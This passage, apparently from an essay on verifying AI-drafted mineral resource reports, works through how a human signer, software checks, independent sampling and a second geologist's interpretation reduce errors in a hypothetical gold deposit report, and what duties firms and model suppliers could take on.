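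**Duties on firms and model suppliers.** Signers seldom control their own deadlines, so a minimum number of hours works only if it also binds the firm. Suppliers are better placed to reduce e. No signer can audit 352 drafts, but a supplier could test each new version on hundreds of deposits already mined, publish the errors by type, and tell signers when a version changes. Suppliers would pass on the cost, and would have to show that the model hadn't learned the outcomes in training. Newfoundland and Labrador's duties on firms are too new to have a record, so the case for this remedy is that firms and suppliers can do work that signers can't.

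### A sign-off file for the invented gold deposit

Suppose an AI model drafts the resource report for the invented deposit, with its 32 holes, 320 assays and 208,000 ounces. The draft again contains 2,000 claims and 40 errors. The signer still has 40 hours at a desk but now divides the claims by type. Suppose also that separate software catches 95 per cent of the errors in copied and calculated figures, and that the signer catches 90 per cent of those in descriptions and 60 per cent of those in judgements.

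| Type of claim | Claims | Errors in draft | Method | Signer's hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied or calculated figures | 1,500 | 28 | Software checks all, signer examines 60 warnings | 6 | 1.4 |
| Descriptions and cited sources | 460 | 8 | Signer checks 100 at random | 10 | 6.4 |
| Judgements on geology, categories and prices | 40 | 4 | Signer spends half an hour on each | 20 | 1.6 |
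| Record of checks | | | Signer writes it | 4 | |
| Total | 2,000 | 40 | | 40 | 9.4 |

About nine errors remain instead of 33, and most of the nine are in the descriptions, where they do least harm. The result depends heavily on how well the software catches errors. If it caught only 60 per cent of the errors in figures, about 19 would remain.

The signer also sets an error limit in advance. If the signer finds more than four errors in the 100 random checks, the draft goes back to the company, regardless of the filing deadline.

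None of this would expose bad source data, so the signer spends two more days at the site. They collect ten fresh core samples without notice and send them to a laboratory they choose. The original laboratory sends all 320 certificates straight to the signer, and software compares them with the database. Meanwhile, a second geologist spends a day drawing the vein from the raw drill results without seeing the draft. The three extra days cost $4,500 at $1,500 a day, before travel and assays.

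The checks change the report in several places. The AI model had stopped to ask before excluding three high assays. The signer capped them instead, and the file records that decision and the reason for it. The software warns that the draft applies one density, 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, at every depth. The signer has the weathered core measured and uses 2.2 for the top 50 metres, which lowers the total to 199,000 ounces. The company rounds this to 200,000. The ten new assays agree with the old ones closely enough to rule out salting on Busang's scale.

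The second geologist has drawn two short veins at the western end where the draft has a single long one. The signer can't tell which interpretation is right, so they move that ground from indicated to inferred. The indicated share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, and the indicated gold falls from about 125,000 ounces to 99,000.

The company files the report with the data and code, the AI model's version, the checks and their results, both drawings of the vein, and a list of the 360 descriptions that nobody compared with a source. If the professional body selects the report for re-review, it can ask for the working behind any 20 checks. The disagreement about the western end stays in the file until the company drills between the two disputed holes. Drilling there would cost about $30,000, more than six times as much as the three extra days of checking.
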